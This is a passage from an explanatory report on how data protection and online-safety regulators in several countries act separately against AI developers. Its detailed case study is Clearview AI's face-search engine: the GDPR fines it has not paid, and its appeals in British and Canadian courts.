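# Uncoordinated enforcement by many national regulators against one AI developer

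## Why do many regulators act separately against one AI developer?

Parallel enforcement means that authorities in several countries bring separate proceedings against one company over the same conduct. AI products easily attract it because a developer can release a chatbot or an image generator worldwide in one day, while privacy and online safety laws apply only within one country or, at most, the European Union. Four products have drawn such proceedings on a large scale: the face-search engine of the American company Clearview AI, OpenAI's ChatGPT, the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

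After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law, looked into its app in 13 European countries, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). South Korea's authority ran its own case, and governments including those of the United States, Australia and Taiwan barred the app from official devices.

The figure of 13 slightly overstates how much regulators have done. It counts Belgium and Portugal because consumer organisations filed complaints there, and Ireland because of a request for information that had no public follow-up. Andrews gathered answers from ten authorities in late February 2025 for *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances*. Some had warned the public, others were waiting for news from fellow regulators, and Italy's authority, the Garante, was one of the few with an active investigation.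 Which regulators act depends a lot on who complains and where. The consumer group Euroconsumers took its complaint to Italy first because it expected the Garante, which had already acted against ChatGPT, to take the case.

### Legal reach and power to enforce

These laws apply where the users are, even if the developer is based elsewhere. One release can therefore break both South Korean privacy law and British online-safety law, and neither country's regulator has authority over the other's law. Some rules vary even within the EU. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets 16 as the age at which a child can consent alone to an online service's use of personal data, but lets each country lower it to as low as 13.

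A country's law can easily apply to a company abroad without the country having the power to enforce it. A parliament can extend the law's reach by passing a statute, but to make the company pay or obey, the state needs something it can act against, such as an office or a bank account, or failing that, a foreign court willing to help.

Foreign courts seldom agree to collect a regulator's fine. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's national privacy authorities sit, commissioned the *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (2024) mainly to find out what legal options the authorities have for collecting fines in the United States. American courts will generally enforce a foreign judgment for a sum of money if it is final, conclusive and enforceable where it was issued. This would help a European who had won compensation, according to Practical Privacy's *Could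 data subjects or EU supervisory authorities use the US court system*, which draws on *Enforceability of GDPR*, a commentary from The Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute. But American courts also have an old rule against recognising foreign fines and penal judgments, so a user with a court award may be able to collect from an American developer when a national authority cannot.

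The EU similarly limits foreign enforcement on its own territory. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court or agency that orders a company to hand over personal data can count on European recognition only if the order rests on an international agreement. Article 50 requires the European Commission and national authorities to develop ways of helping foreign counterparts with enforcement, but they have made little progress. Kastlová (2026), in *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation*, drew on answers from 18 authorities in the EU, its close neighbours and countries whose privacy law the EU accepts as adequate. Even in this friendly group, the lack of a mechanism for enforcing decisions abroad was among the gaps authorities named most often.

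DeepSeek is a clear example of a company that regulators have jurisdiction over but cannot control. Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question* recounts that the company at first denied that EU law applied to it, and that every authority that considered this argument rejected it. A year later, Italy's ban was still in force and the company was still operating worldwide.

### How the GDPR brings in every national authority at once

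The GDPR combines a long legal reach with what Kastlová rates as the world's most advanced system of cross-border cooperation between regulators. Three articles determine whether an AI developer benefits from that system.

Article 3 determines which companies the law applies to. It covers any company with an establishment in the EU, meaning a real and stable presence such as a subsidiary. Under Article 3(2), the law also covers companies without an establishment there if they handle the personal data of people in the EU in connection with offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour in the EU. The goods or services do not have to be paid for, so a free chatbot can qualify.

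The offer has to be aimed at people in the EU. The EDPB's guidelines on territorial scope give the example of an Australian news app for customers with Australian phone numbers, which does not come under the GDPR just because a subscriber opens it on holiday in Germany. In another example, the GDPR covers an American start-up with no European office whose city-map app includes Paris and Rome. The fact that a website loads in a European browser is not enough to show intent, so authorities look for further signs, such as prices in euros or advertising aimed at one EU country.

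The article does not expressly require that a company monitoring Europeans meant to target them, but the EDPB still looks for a purpose behind the data collection, typically tracking people online to profile them. The article can therefore apply to a company that monitors Europeans without selling them anything, which matters for a face-search engine that gathers their photographs.

Article 27 requires companies covered by Article 3(2) to appoint an EU representative, a person or firm in one of the countries where the affected people are. Public bodies and occasional, low-risk processing are exempt, but a mass-market chatbot is unlikely to qualify for the second exemption. Authorities can address letters, orders and fines to the representative, but they cannot make it pay in the company's place, because it is liable only for keeping records and supplying information. DeepSeek named its representative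 in late May 2025, about four months after the Italian ban.

Under Article 55 of the GDPR, each authority acts on the territory of its own country. The number of regulators that act against one company depends on Article 56, the one-stop shop. If a company has its main establishment in one EU country and its data processing affects people in several, Article 56 makes that country's regulator the lead authority. The GDPR's section on *Competence, tasks and powers* makes the lead the company's "sole interlocutor" for that processing. Other authorities can raise reasoned objections to the lead's draft decision if the company also has an establishment in their country, if the processing substantially affects their residents, or if they have received a complaint.

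A company cannot pick a lenient lead authority. Its main establishment is normally the place of its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office takes the decisions about personal data and can put them into effect. The EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor’s lead supervisory authority* (2023) put the burden of proof on the company. According to the guidelines, the GDPR has no rule for a company that has offices in several EU countries but takes all its decisions outside Europe, a gap that matters for foreign AI developers. The guidelines advise such a company to designate an office with the authority to implement decisions and enough assets to bear liability, because otherwise it has no lead authority.

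A company with no EU establishment cannot use the one-stop shop. It must deal with the authority of every country in which it is active, and each authority can separately investigate, ban or fine it (whether the law permits several penalties for one act is a separate question). For example, a developer with a European headquarters reports a data breach to its lead authority, while a developer without one must notify the authorities of all the countries where affected people live. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes updated guidelines on personal data breach notification* reasonably questions whether authorities could enforce that duty.

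By the EDPB's reading, every authority could act against DeepSeek because the company had no establishment in the EU, so the one-stop shop did not apply. Marco Scialdone of Euroconsumers told Andrews that the reason was DeepSeek's failure to appoint a representative, but on the EDPB's reading a representative does not trigger the one-stop shop. DeepSeek's appointment of one in May 2025 therefore gave the authorities a contact but did not reduce the number that could act.

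A developer with no establishment in Europe may face separate action from authorities in all 30 countries that apply the GDPR. But it also has no office or assets there through which any of them could compel it to comply, so quite possibly none of them could collect a fine. A developer with a large Irish subsidiary, by contrast, answers to one lead authority and has assets that authority could seize.

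If a company creates its main establishment during a proceeding, all its pending cases pass to the new lead regulator, according to an EDPB opinion summarised by the legal news service JD Supra. The Court of Rome has applied the one-stop shop even to conduct that ended before the establishment existed. *Establish, Then Escape?* disputes this reading.

The one-stop shop also leaves some authorities free to act on their own. A company with an Irish lead authority can still face action from the British regulator, because Britain removed Article 56, on the competence of lead authorities, from its version of the GDPR on 31 December 2020. It can also face action from prosecutors in EU countries and, if it runs one of the largest platforms, from the Commission under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content.

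### Four degrees of coordination

Authorities pursuing the same developer can cooperate to varying degrees. At one extreme, they have no contact, and each opens its own case and learns what the others are doing from the press.

Regulators cooperate one degree more closely when they exchange information informally. Officials share general information, compare notes in international forums and watch one another's announcements, but each regulator still runs its own case. Kastlová found that cooperation outside the GDPR system is mostly of this kind, and that a few countries account for most of it. The EDPB's ChatGPT task force, which the board extended to DeepSeek in early 2025, did similar work among authorities inside Europe in a case that had no lead authority.

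In a joint investigation, several authorities run one inquiry, after which each may issue its own order under its own law. This reduces duplication, but the legal obstacles are considerable. France's authority can give investigative help to a foreign counterpart only if the foreign ministry has concluded a binding agreement, and Switzerland's must first have a guarantee that the counterpart would do the same. Competition regulators cooperate more closely. Many work under treaties that set out mutual assistance, and companies in merger cases often sign waivers that let agencies exchange confidential files. An AI developer under investigation has less reason to sign one than a company waiting for permission to merge.

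The closest form of coordination is a single lead authority, modeled on the GDPR's one-stop shop. One regulator investigates and drafts the decision, the others comment or object, and the company deals only with the lead regulator.

Real cases mix these degrees. European authorities pursued DeepSeek separately while exchanging information through the task force, and South Korea's regulator ran its own proceeding in the same months. A case can also move from one degree to another. ChatGPT had no lead authority in Europe when it launched, but gained one in February 2024 when OpenAI's Irish establishment was recognized.

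### The authorities and their tools

Privacy authorities usually move first, but they are only one of several kinds of public body with a claim on an AI product.

| Kind of authority | Examples | Usual tools |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Italy's Garante, France's CNIL, Ireland's DPC, Britain's ICO, South Korea's PIPC | Warnings, orders to change or delete, bans on processing, fines |
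| Online-safety regulator | Britain's Ofcom, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the European Commission under the DSA | Demands for information, orders, fines |
| Communications ministry | Indonesia's communications ministry | Orders to internet providers to block a site or app |
| Prosecutor | The Paris prosecutor's office | Criminal investigation, searches, charges |
| Security or cybersecurity agency | Agencies in the United States, Taiwan and Australia | Bans on government devices |

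Powers differ considerably within each row. Every authority under the GDPR has the same powers, which range from warnings and reprimands to fines, orders to erase data and permanent bans on processing. Elsewhere, an authority may only be able to make recommendations. When Canada's federal privacy commissioner investigated Clearview, it could publish a finding that the company had broken the law but could not itself order the company to stop. A recommendation still has some force, because it can bring publicity and other authorities can build on the finding, but the company may lawfully decline to follow it.

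Enforcement tools also differ in whose cooperation they need. An order or a fine works only if the developer obeys or has assets within reach. Blocking doesn't need the developer's cooperation, because the state instructs domestic internet providers. App-store removal depends on Apple and Google, which can refuse. Christakis reports that both companies declined to remove DeepSeek's app after Berlin's privacy commissioner notified them under the DSA that it was illegal content. No app-store measure would have affected copies of the model itself, because DeepSeek had released it under an open licence and anyone could run it on their own machines.

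Because so many authorities and powers are involved, the number of investigations is a poor measure of how strong oversight is. A fairer comparison looks at the findings, the remedies and the developer's response in each case. The findings cover which conduct each authority judged unlawful, under which law, and whether authorities examining the same product agreed. The remedies range from a recommendation to a fine or a ban. The developer's response is the hardest to establish. The developer may have ignored an order, appealed, paid, left the country or changed the product. A change can be a local fix, which covers only the users or people of one country, or a global fix, which changes the model or product everywhere. Developers also change products for commercial reasons or because of embarrassing press coverage, so a change that follows an order is not always a result of it.

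## What did European Union regulators order Clearview AI to do, and did it obey?

Clearview AI sells police forces a search engine for faces. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a security camera, and gets back other photographs of that person with links to the web pages where they appeared. Authorities in six EU countries have found that the New York company broke the GDPR, and four of them have fined it a total of €95.7 million. As far as anyone has reported, Clearview has paid none of the fines, and its database has kept growing.

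### How the search works, and why it cannot sort people by country

CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022), the decision in which the French authority fined the company, describes the technology in detail. Clearview's software crawls millions of websites and copies every image that contains a face. It takes pictures from social networks, employers' staff pages, blogs, news articles and YouTube videos, including anything on a social network that a visitor can see without logging in. It does not filter out children. It skipped only a few hundred addresses belonging to popular adult sites.

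The software calculates a biometric template for each face, which is a set of numbers describing it. These numbers capture features such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the jaw, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on face search. Two photographs of the same person produce similar templates. When a customer uploads a picture, the software calculates its template, searches the database for close matches and shows those photographs with their web addresses and sometimes the place where they were taken. The links often lead to social media accounts or news stories, so a customer who has only a picture of someone's face can learn that person's name, employer and friends.

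An ordinary photograph is personal data if someone can recognise the person in it, but it becomes biometric data only when software extracts a template that can identify the person. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of biometric data of this kind except in a short list of cases, such as explicit consent.

A face template doesn't show where a person lives. Hoan Ton-That, who founded Clearview and was then its chief executive, used this as a defence. He argued that the company cannot delete the data of French residents because nobody can tell from a public photo whether someone is a French citizen. The GDPR protects people who are in the EU regardless of citizenship, but residence is just as hard to determine from a photo. Some photos carry location data or come from French websites, but a picture of a Lyon resident on an American social network may do neither, and a picture taken in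 Paris may show a tourist.

If a person sends Clearview her photo, the company can easily run it through its own search engine and delete the matches. But its crawler will probably find her face again, and the company could recognise and discard the new pictures only by keeping a template of her face. Clearview has no similar way to find everyone in a whole population. To be sure of obeying an order that covers everyone in France, it would have to delete every face it could not place outside France, or close the database. A national order therefore requires something close to a global fix. In its dispute with the British regulator, Clearview similarly argued that a deletion order could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

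### Coordinated complaints, separate decisions

On 27 May 2021 four campaign groups filed complaints against Clearview AI in five countries. Privacy International went to the French and British authorities, the Hermes Centre to the Italian one, Homo Digitalis to the Greek one and noyb to the Austrian one. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* says the groups wanted regulators to coordinate their response to a cross-border problem, because individuals had been complaining on their own and the authorities in Hamburg and Sweden had acted in isolation.

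The authorities still decided separately. Clearview has no establishment in the EU, so the GDPR's one-stop shop did not apply, and the French authority, CNIL, claimed competence only over French territory. Other European regulators did give CNIL much of what it knew about the crawler and the search results, under the GDPR's mutual assistance rules. The authorities' decisions came at very different times. CNIL issued its first order six months after the complaints, the Italian authority imposed its fine after eight months, and the Austrian authority took almost two years. The Dutch authority, which was not among the five, ran its own investigation and decided almost three years after the complaints.

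| Authority | Decision | Main breaches found | Order | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 2021 | Refusal to erase data | Erasure | None |
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | No legal basis; unlawful use of biometric data; breaches of the limits on purpose and storage; failures on information and access; no EU representative | Stop collecting data on people in Italy, erase what it holds, name an EU representative | €20m |
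| Greece | 13 July 2022 | No legal basis; unlawful use of biometric data; failures on information and access; no EU representative | Stop collecting data on people in Greece, erase what it holds | €20m |
| France | 17 October 2022 and 13 April 2023 | No legal basis; failures on access and erasure; refusal to cooperate | Stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis, erase what it holds | €20m, then €5.2m for non-compliance |
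| Austria | 10 May 2023 | Unlawful processing | Erase one complainant's data | None |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | No legal basis; unlawful use of biometric data; failures on information and access; no EU representative | Four orders to end the breaches | €30.5m, plus up to €5.1m for continued breach |

The fines total €95.7 million, or €100.8 million if the Dutch penalties for continued breach reach their maximum. Vlačihová gives a total of €107 million, but her list also includes the British fine.

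The authorities agreed that the GDPR applies to Clearview and that the company has no right to the data. CNIL, the French authority, considered the six legal grounds that the GDPR allows and found only "legitimate interests" worth discussing, because Clearview had no one's consent, no contract with the people in the photos and no public task. Under that ground, a company may use personal data for its own purposes unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh its interests. CNIL reasoned that Clearview's interest was commercial, even if its customers were police. People who post a picture may expect strangers to look at it, but they do not expect a company to turn it into a template and sell searches of it, and most have never heard of the software. The Dutch authority also decided that people's rights outweighed Clearview's interest, according to Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition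 Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

The smaller findings vary more. The Italian decision was the broadest. Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview Al Inc* lists the articles it cited, including the rules against reusing data for a new purpose and keeping it too long. The EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* and *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* list almost the same breaches. Unlike the other three, the French authority found no separate breach of the ban on using biometric data, though it took the sensitivity of that data into account when it set the fine. It was also the one that penalised Clearview for refusing to cooperate.

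Several authorities examined how Clearview responded to people who asked what data it held on them. One complainant in France got an answer after seven letters and more than four months. The company had asked her for an identity document although it already had a photograph and enough information to identify her. It finally sent her a set of search results and a link to its privacy policy. That policy let people ask only twice a year and only about data from the previous twelve months, and CNIL found no basis for either limit. The Dutch authority found two requests that Clearview had not answered.

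The regulators' orders differed far more than their findings. Italy, Greece and France told Clearview to stop collecting the data of people on their territory and to erase what it held, and Italy also told it to appoint an EU representative, according to EDPB's *Facial recognition*. The Greek order banned any use of facial recognition on people in Greece and required immediate deletion, according to Homo Digitalis (2022). Austria's authority examined the same product under the same law but ordered deletion for only one complainant. Privacy International notes that it left open a general ban later. Each order applies only within its own country, so none protects people in Spain or Poland.

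For the most serious breaches, an authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The percentage would set the maximum only if Clearview's turnover exceeded €500 million, and Clearview never told the French authority what its turnover was. Three authorities therefore fined it €20 million each. The Dutch fine is higher, presumably because it is a total for several breaches.

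Separate action made the sanction heavier here, at least on paper. A single lead authority applying the French or Greek approach would have stopped at €20 million. Four authorities acting separately imposed nearly five times as much, which is almost three quarters of the €130 million at which the press had valued the company in early 2021. The Dutch authority also used the earlier decisions. It reasoned that a company that carries on after other EU authorities have sanctioned it must be doing so deliberately, the Library of Congress reports, and intent makes a breach more serious. Later cases can therefore build on earlier ones without formal coordination. But a company that would lose most of its value by paying has a strong reason to stay out of Europe, and each new fine adds to that reason.

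The national investigations also duplicated work. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom, which had complained about Clearview in 2023, said the Dutch investigation brought no new facts to light because Italy, France, Greece and Britain had investigated the same issues two or more years earlier. The group still welcomed the decision for the signal it sent within the Netherlands, according to Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024).

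### Does EU law apply to Clearview?

Clearview has consistently denied that the GDPR applies to it. After the Dutch fine, its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, told TNW (2024) that the company had no place of business or customers in the Netherlands or the EU, and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. He called the decision unlawful, "devoid of due process" and unenforceable. Ton-That responded similarly to the French fine in 2022, saying that Clearview had no clients or premises in France (Fortune, 2024).

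Clearview told the Dutch authority that it served only intelligence and investigation services outside the EU, but that had not always been the case. Documents that BuzzFeed obtained in 2020 showed between 51 and 100 searches from the Dutch police, as well as searches from Belgium, Computable reports. Most customers at the time were on free trials that usually lasted 30 days. Clearview defended itself before the Italian authority by saying that it had been conducting tests to support a rollout, according to Biometric Update's *Italian privacy authority fines Clearview AI €20M, orders biometrics deletion*. None of this shows that Clearview has European customers now.

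The authorities relied on the GDPR's rule on monitoring, which can apply to a company with no European customers. CNIL first reasoned that Clearview collects data from global social networks without geographical limit, so its database must contain people in France. It then treated a search result as a profile, because the photos, the pages around them and the location data reveal a person's habits and interests. Posting a photo is itself behaviour, because it reflects a choice about how much of one's life to show. A customer can also repeat a search months later and see what has changed. The GDPR requires only that the processing be "related to" monitoring, so it does not matter if Clearview's own purpose is identification.

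The authority's reasoning depends heavily on that last step, which spares it from having to decide whether Clearview monitors anyone itself or only equips customers who do. The point is open to dispute, because the EDPB's guidelines warn that not all online collection of data counts as monitoring. Burt reports that in October 2026 Clearview was still arguing in Britain that its technology does not monitor behaviour. According to noyb, the company challenged none of the EU decisions, so no court there has ruled on the authorities' reading in these cases. In the Netherlands, Clearview filed no objection and so lost its right to appeal. This makes Mulcaire's complaint about due process hard to credit. The French authority had also summoned the company to its hearing by signed-for letter, and nobody attended.

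### Unpaid fines and a growing database

Clearview answered the French authority once, in November 2020, when it returned a partly completed questionnaire. After that it ignored the order of November 2021, two reminders and the investigator's report. The October 2022 decision gave it two months to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. Clearview sent no proof of compliance, and in April 2023 the authority demanded another €5.2 million, equal to 52 days of penalties, as set out in the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). The daily penalty probably put little pressure on Clearview, which evidently did not expect to pay.

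*How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia, gives the fullest account of what happened to the fines. Clearview had paid nothing by April 2025. In Greece, the process failed before collection could begin. The authority sent its decision to the foreign ministry, which passed it to the Greek consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address. A consular document from September 2024 records that no company representative came to receive it. Italy tried the same route and got no reply. Its state lawyers then advised the authority to hire an American law firm.

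The regulators could not have collected the money even if delivery had succeeded. No treaty provides for the United States to collect such fines for Greece or Italy, and American courts do not enforce foreign penalties. The Greek authority told Solomon that it could not register the fine for collection because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. Greek officials had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight. One of them called this a "name and shame" strategy and said that the authority did not expect payment. By that official's account, the decision did not fail merely because Clearview didn't pay, but the publicity has not visibly changed what Clearview does.

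Whether Clearview deleted anything is harder to establish, because no European authority can inspect its servers. The Italian data was still there in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. The newsroom Solomon asked Clearview what data it held on one of Solomon's reporters and got no answer. In the Hamburg case, however, Clearview claimed to have deleted certain data, which Solomon sees as contradicting the company's position that EU regulators have no authority over it. The claim is technically plausible, since one person is easy to remove, unlike a whole population. A single unverified statement is weak evidence, but the narrowest kind of order may have achieved more than the broad ones.

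The growth of Clearview's database also suggests that the company did not obey. Clearview advertised more than 3 billion images around the time of the 2021 complaints. The French authority put the figure at over 20 billion in 2022, the Dutch one at more than 30 billion in 2024, and by May 2025 it had passed 60 billion. These are worldwide totals, so they do not prove that Clearview kept collecting images of Europeans. But Clearview says it cannot tell French faces from others, so it could hardly have excluded them.

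The situation appears unchanged in late 2026. In June, Vlačihová described the case as Europe regulating without enforcing, and Clearview had still not appointed an EU representative. No payment has been reported since.

People inside the EU now seem able to access Clearview's tool only through a virtual private network, which hides the user's location. Solomon suspects that the company made this change to limit regulators' attention. At most, it makes searching harder for police in the EU. Police elsewhere, such as in Texas, can still search for Europeans.

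### Customers, directors and American help

With the company out of reach, regulators and campaigners looked for someone else to pursue. Blocking the website, as some states do with chatbots, would not have solved the problem. The Dutch authority told Computable that it had no power to make internet providers block Clearview, that the servers were all outside the EU, and that customers could run searches without the website. More fundamentally, a block protects people who might use a service, and the people in Clearview's database are not its users.

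The Dutch authority instead warned potential customers that Dutch organisations may not lawfully use Clearview and could expect heavy fines if they did, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*. Dutch police forces and companies have addresses and bank accounts in the Netherlands, so this threat is credible, unlike the fine against Clearview. Bits of Freedom thought that much would be gained if the decision kept public bodies and businesses from using the product. The warning can close the Dutch market to Clearview, but the company says it has no customers there, and the warning does not remove Dutch people's faces from its database.

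The same authority also opened an inquiry into whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors are responsible if they know the company is violating the GDPR, can stop it and do not. Their knowledge should not be hard to prove after so many published decisions. The authority was also examining whether police could arrest directors who enter the EU, and said it would ask for new Dutch and EU legislation if no existing remedy worked. It conceded that nobody had used personal liability for this kind of GDPR fine before. Little about the inquiry has become public since, and when Solomon requested documents, the authority replied that even the file names would reveal too much.

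Italy sought help in the United States. Guido Scorza, a commissioner of the Italian authority, said in 2025 that he was working with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to notify Clearview officially, and suggested that an American judge could then order it to comply, as Biometric Update reports. France's authority has reportedly approached the commission too. Notification would at least remove the obstacle that stopped the Greek and Italian cases at the consular stage. Scorza seems optimistic about a court order, given how American courts treat foreign fines, and he regretted that there was no international convention to rely on. The politics are also unfavourable. Solomon describes an American administration that protects its technology companies from foreign sanctions, and the government's own immigration enforcement agency is among Clearview's main customers.

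In the most recent attempt, noyb announced on 28 October 2025 that it had filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). Article 84 of the GDPR lets countries add their own penalties, and section 63 of Austria's data protection act makes certain violations a crime. A prosecutor can prosecute individuals and use criminal procedures that work across the EU. The Austrian authority could do neither when it ordered deletion for one complainant. In 2021, an expert study for the EDPB had suggested treating serious GDPR violations like cross-border criminal matters. The managers could face prison, but noyb acknowledges that the risk is greatest if they travel to Europe.

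## How did Clearview fare in the courts of Britain, Canada and Australia?

Clearview did not challenge the EU decisions, but it contested the British, Canadian and Australian ones and has lost most of the rulings. Most of the judges agreed that a foreign company can fall under a country's privacy law by collecting images of its residents' faces from the internet. The litigation has been slow, and the British case is still running four and a half years after the fine.

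| Place | Regulator's decision | Rulings so far | Time from decision to latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | May 2022: fine of £7.55m, order to stop collecting and delete | First-tier Tribunal for Clearview (October 2023), Upper Tribunal for the regulator (October 2025) | 3 years 5 months |
| British Columbia | December 2021: ban on serving local clients, "best efforts" to stop collecting and delete | Supreme Court of British Columbia (December 2024) and Court of Appeal (February 2026), both for the regulator | 4 years 2 months |
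| Alberta | December 2021: similar order | Court of King's Bench, partly for each side (May 2025) | 3 years 5 months |
| Québec | December 2021: similar order | Court of Québec (2025) | More than 3 years |
| Australia | October 2021: order to stop collecting and delete, no fine | Administrative Appeals Tribunal, mainly for the regulator (May 2023) | 1 year 7 months |

### Britain and the foreign police defence

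The British regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7,552,800 in May 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting British residents' data and to delete what it already held. The ICO found breaches similar to those in the EU decisions. British clients had run 721 trial searches between June 2019 and March 2020, but Clearview had no office in Britain and by 2022 served only customers outside Britain and the EU.

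Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears initial challenges to the ICO's decisions. The tribunal considered only whether the ICO had jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal's judgment on the next appeal, *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), sets out the First-tier Tribunal's reasoning at length.

The First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview's customers were monitoring behaviour, even if they ran only one search. It decided that a description of behaviour needs a verb, so smoking or driving a car is behaviour but a person's height is not. Search results show people doing such things, and police use the results to find people and decide what to do about them. The tribunal did not consider Clearview itself to be monitoring behaviour, because sorting faces by numerical similarity reveals nothing about what anyone does. But the customers could not do their monitoring without Clearview's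 database, and the GDPR also covers processing "related to" monitoring, so Clearview came within its territorial reach.

The ICO lost on a different point, the GDPR's exception for activities outside the scope of EU law, which Britain kept when it left the EU. Both sides accepted that the law could not govern the acts of foreign governments. Clearview's general counsel testified that all its customers did police or national security work, in countries such as the United States, Brazil and Mexico, and the ICO had no evidence against this. In October 2023, eleven months after the hearing, the tribunal ruled that Clearview's own processing was exempt too.

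Under that ruling, a private company could have collected every British face on the public internet as long as it sold searches only to foreign states. The GDPR excludes certain state functions because a separate EU directive and human rights law cover them. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* warns that both could escape the law, the company because it serves a state and the state because it relies on a company.

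Three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025. They read the exception as covering only matters that EU countries have kept for themselves, so it does not concern what a company's foreign customers do. Clearview had argued that its work and the customer's merge at the moment of a search, like "two sides of the same coin", and that regulating the company would therefore indirectly regulate foreign states. The judges held that Clearview and its customers perform separate tasks one after another, which are no more merged than those of any two parties who exchange data.

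Clearview also had trouble keeping its arguments consistent. It had to be closely tied to its customers to benefit from the exemption, but it stressed its independence from them to show that its processing was unrelated to their monitoring. It did not claim to be the agent of any state, and the judges had seen no legal authority that gives immunity to an independent company selling its services to a state.

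The Upper Tribunal went further than the lower tribunal and decided that Clearview itself monitors people. The ICO's barrister had compared Clearview to a hotel that leaves a camera recording in its lobby. The judges agreed that such a hotel monitors its guests even if nobody ever watches the recording, because it makes the recording so that someone can. Clearview likewise gathers pictures of the same person over time and files them by face so that customers can look them up. When the company objected that it does not sort its data by behaviour, the judges replied that anyone who wants to watch people would sort the data by identity, as Clearview does. They also confirmed, as an alternative basis, that the company's processing is related to its customers' monitoring. Clearview's marketing material supported the ICO on this point because it presented the service as a way to learn about people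 as well as to identify them.

The agreement among European regulators gave the ICO no direct help with its jurisdiction argument. Privacy International had filed the Greek, Austrian and Dutch decisions with the tribunal, but the judges put no weight on them because they would not accept new factual material at that stage.

Clearview also has yet to defend the fine, because the Upper Tribunal ruled only on jurisdiction and sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to consider whether Clearview broke the law and what penalty it deserves. Clearview had argued that its effect on British residents was too small for the GDPR to apply at all. The judges said the size of the effect could matter to the penalty but not to whether the law applies.

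### The Court of Appeal hearing of October 2026

The case has not gone back yet, because Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the parties on 19–21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the grounds as Privacy International, which supports the ICO, described them in its written argument:

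1. Clearview does not itself monitor the behaviour of people in Britain.
2. Its processing is not "related to" monitoring by its customers.
3. Even if it is related, the law does not apply, because the processing is part of a service to foreign states.

Clearview cannot win on the foreign-state argument alone. If the court finds that the company itself monitors people, the appeal fails, because Clearview claims no state exemption for its own activities. It must therefore win on the first ground and on at least one of the other two. The outcome depends heavily on the hotel camera comparison and the broad idea of monitoring it supports.

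No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. The ruling will matter outside Britain because the court is interpreting both the British GDPR and the EU's, which governed Clearview's conduct in Britain until the end of 2020. It will not bind courts in the EU, but they have no ruling of their own on Clearview to follow. If the ICO wins, the First-tier Tribunal can go on to consider whether Clearview's conduct was unlawful.

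### One Canadian investigation, three orders

While the British appeals went on, Clearview was also fighting cases in Canada, as Biometric Update noted. Those cases began in early 2020, when the privacy commissioners of Canada, British Columbia, Alberta and Québec opened a joint investigation after news reports that Clearview was offering its service to Canadian clients. Clearview stopped marketing in British Columbia that July and left the Canadian market during the investigation. The commissioners' report of February 2021 concluded that Clearview had broken the law in all four jurisdictions. They recommended that it stay out of Canada, stop collecting facial data on people there and delete what it had. Clearview confirmed that it had left but called the other recommendations unjustified and impossible to carry out.

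The three provincial commissioners then issued separate orders. British Columbia's commissioner adopted the whole joint report as part of his decision, so, unlike the Dutch authority later in Europe, he did not have to investigate the same facts again. But Clearview challenged each order in a different province's courts, so the regulators still faced duplicated litigation.

The fullest Canadian ruling on jurisdiction is *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), which Justice Iyer wrote for a unanimous Court of Appeal. A Canadian province can regulate an outside company only if there is a "real and substantial connection" between them. Clearview accepted that it had such a connection while it was marketing in British Columbia, but argued that a past trial service could not subject it to the province's law forever. The court held that a regulator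 can still make orders about a company's past conduct after the company leaves. Otherwise, any company under investigation could escape by withdrawing from the market.

The harder question was whether the connection continued after July 2020. Clearview pointed out that it no longer had customers in British Columbia and that there was no evidence of where the servers were. It relied on a 2004 judgment about music downloads, in which Canada's Supreme Court had listed the locations of content providers, servers and users as relevant. Iyer gave those factors less weight because the internet has changed so much since. She drew instead on a later case in which her court found that Google was doing business in British Columbia partly because its crawler gathered information there.

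Clearview's technical defence also worked against it. The company said that its crawler collected images regardless of location, so any pictures from British Columbia were incidental, and that it could not exclude the province. The court reasoned that a business that depends on collecting faces from everywhere depends on access to British Columbia. Clearview warned that, by this reasoning, a single photograph would be enough to bring a company under provincial law. The court answered that it was ruling on the systematic collection of billions of images.

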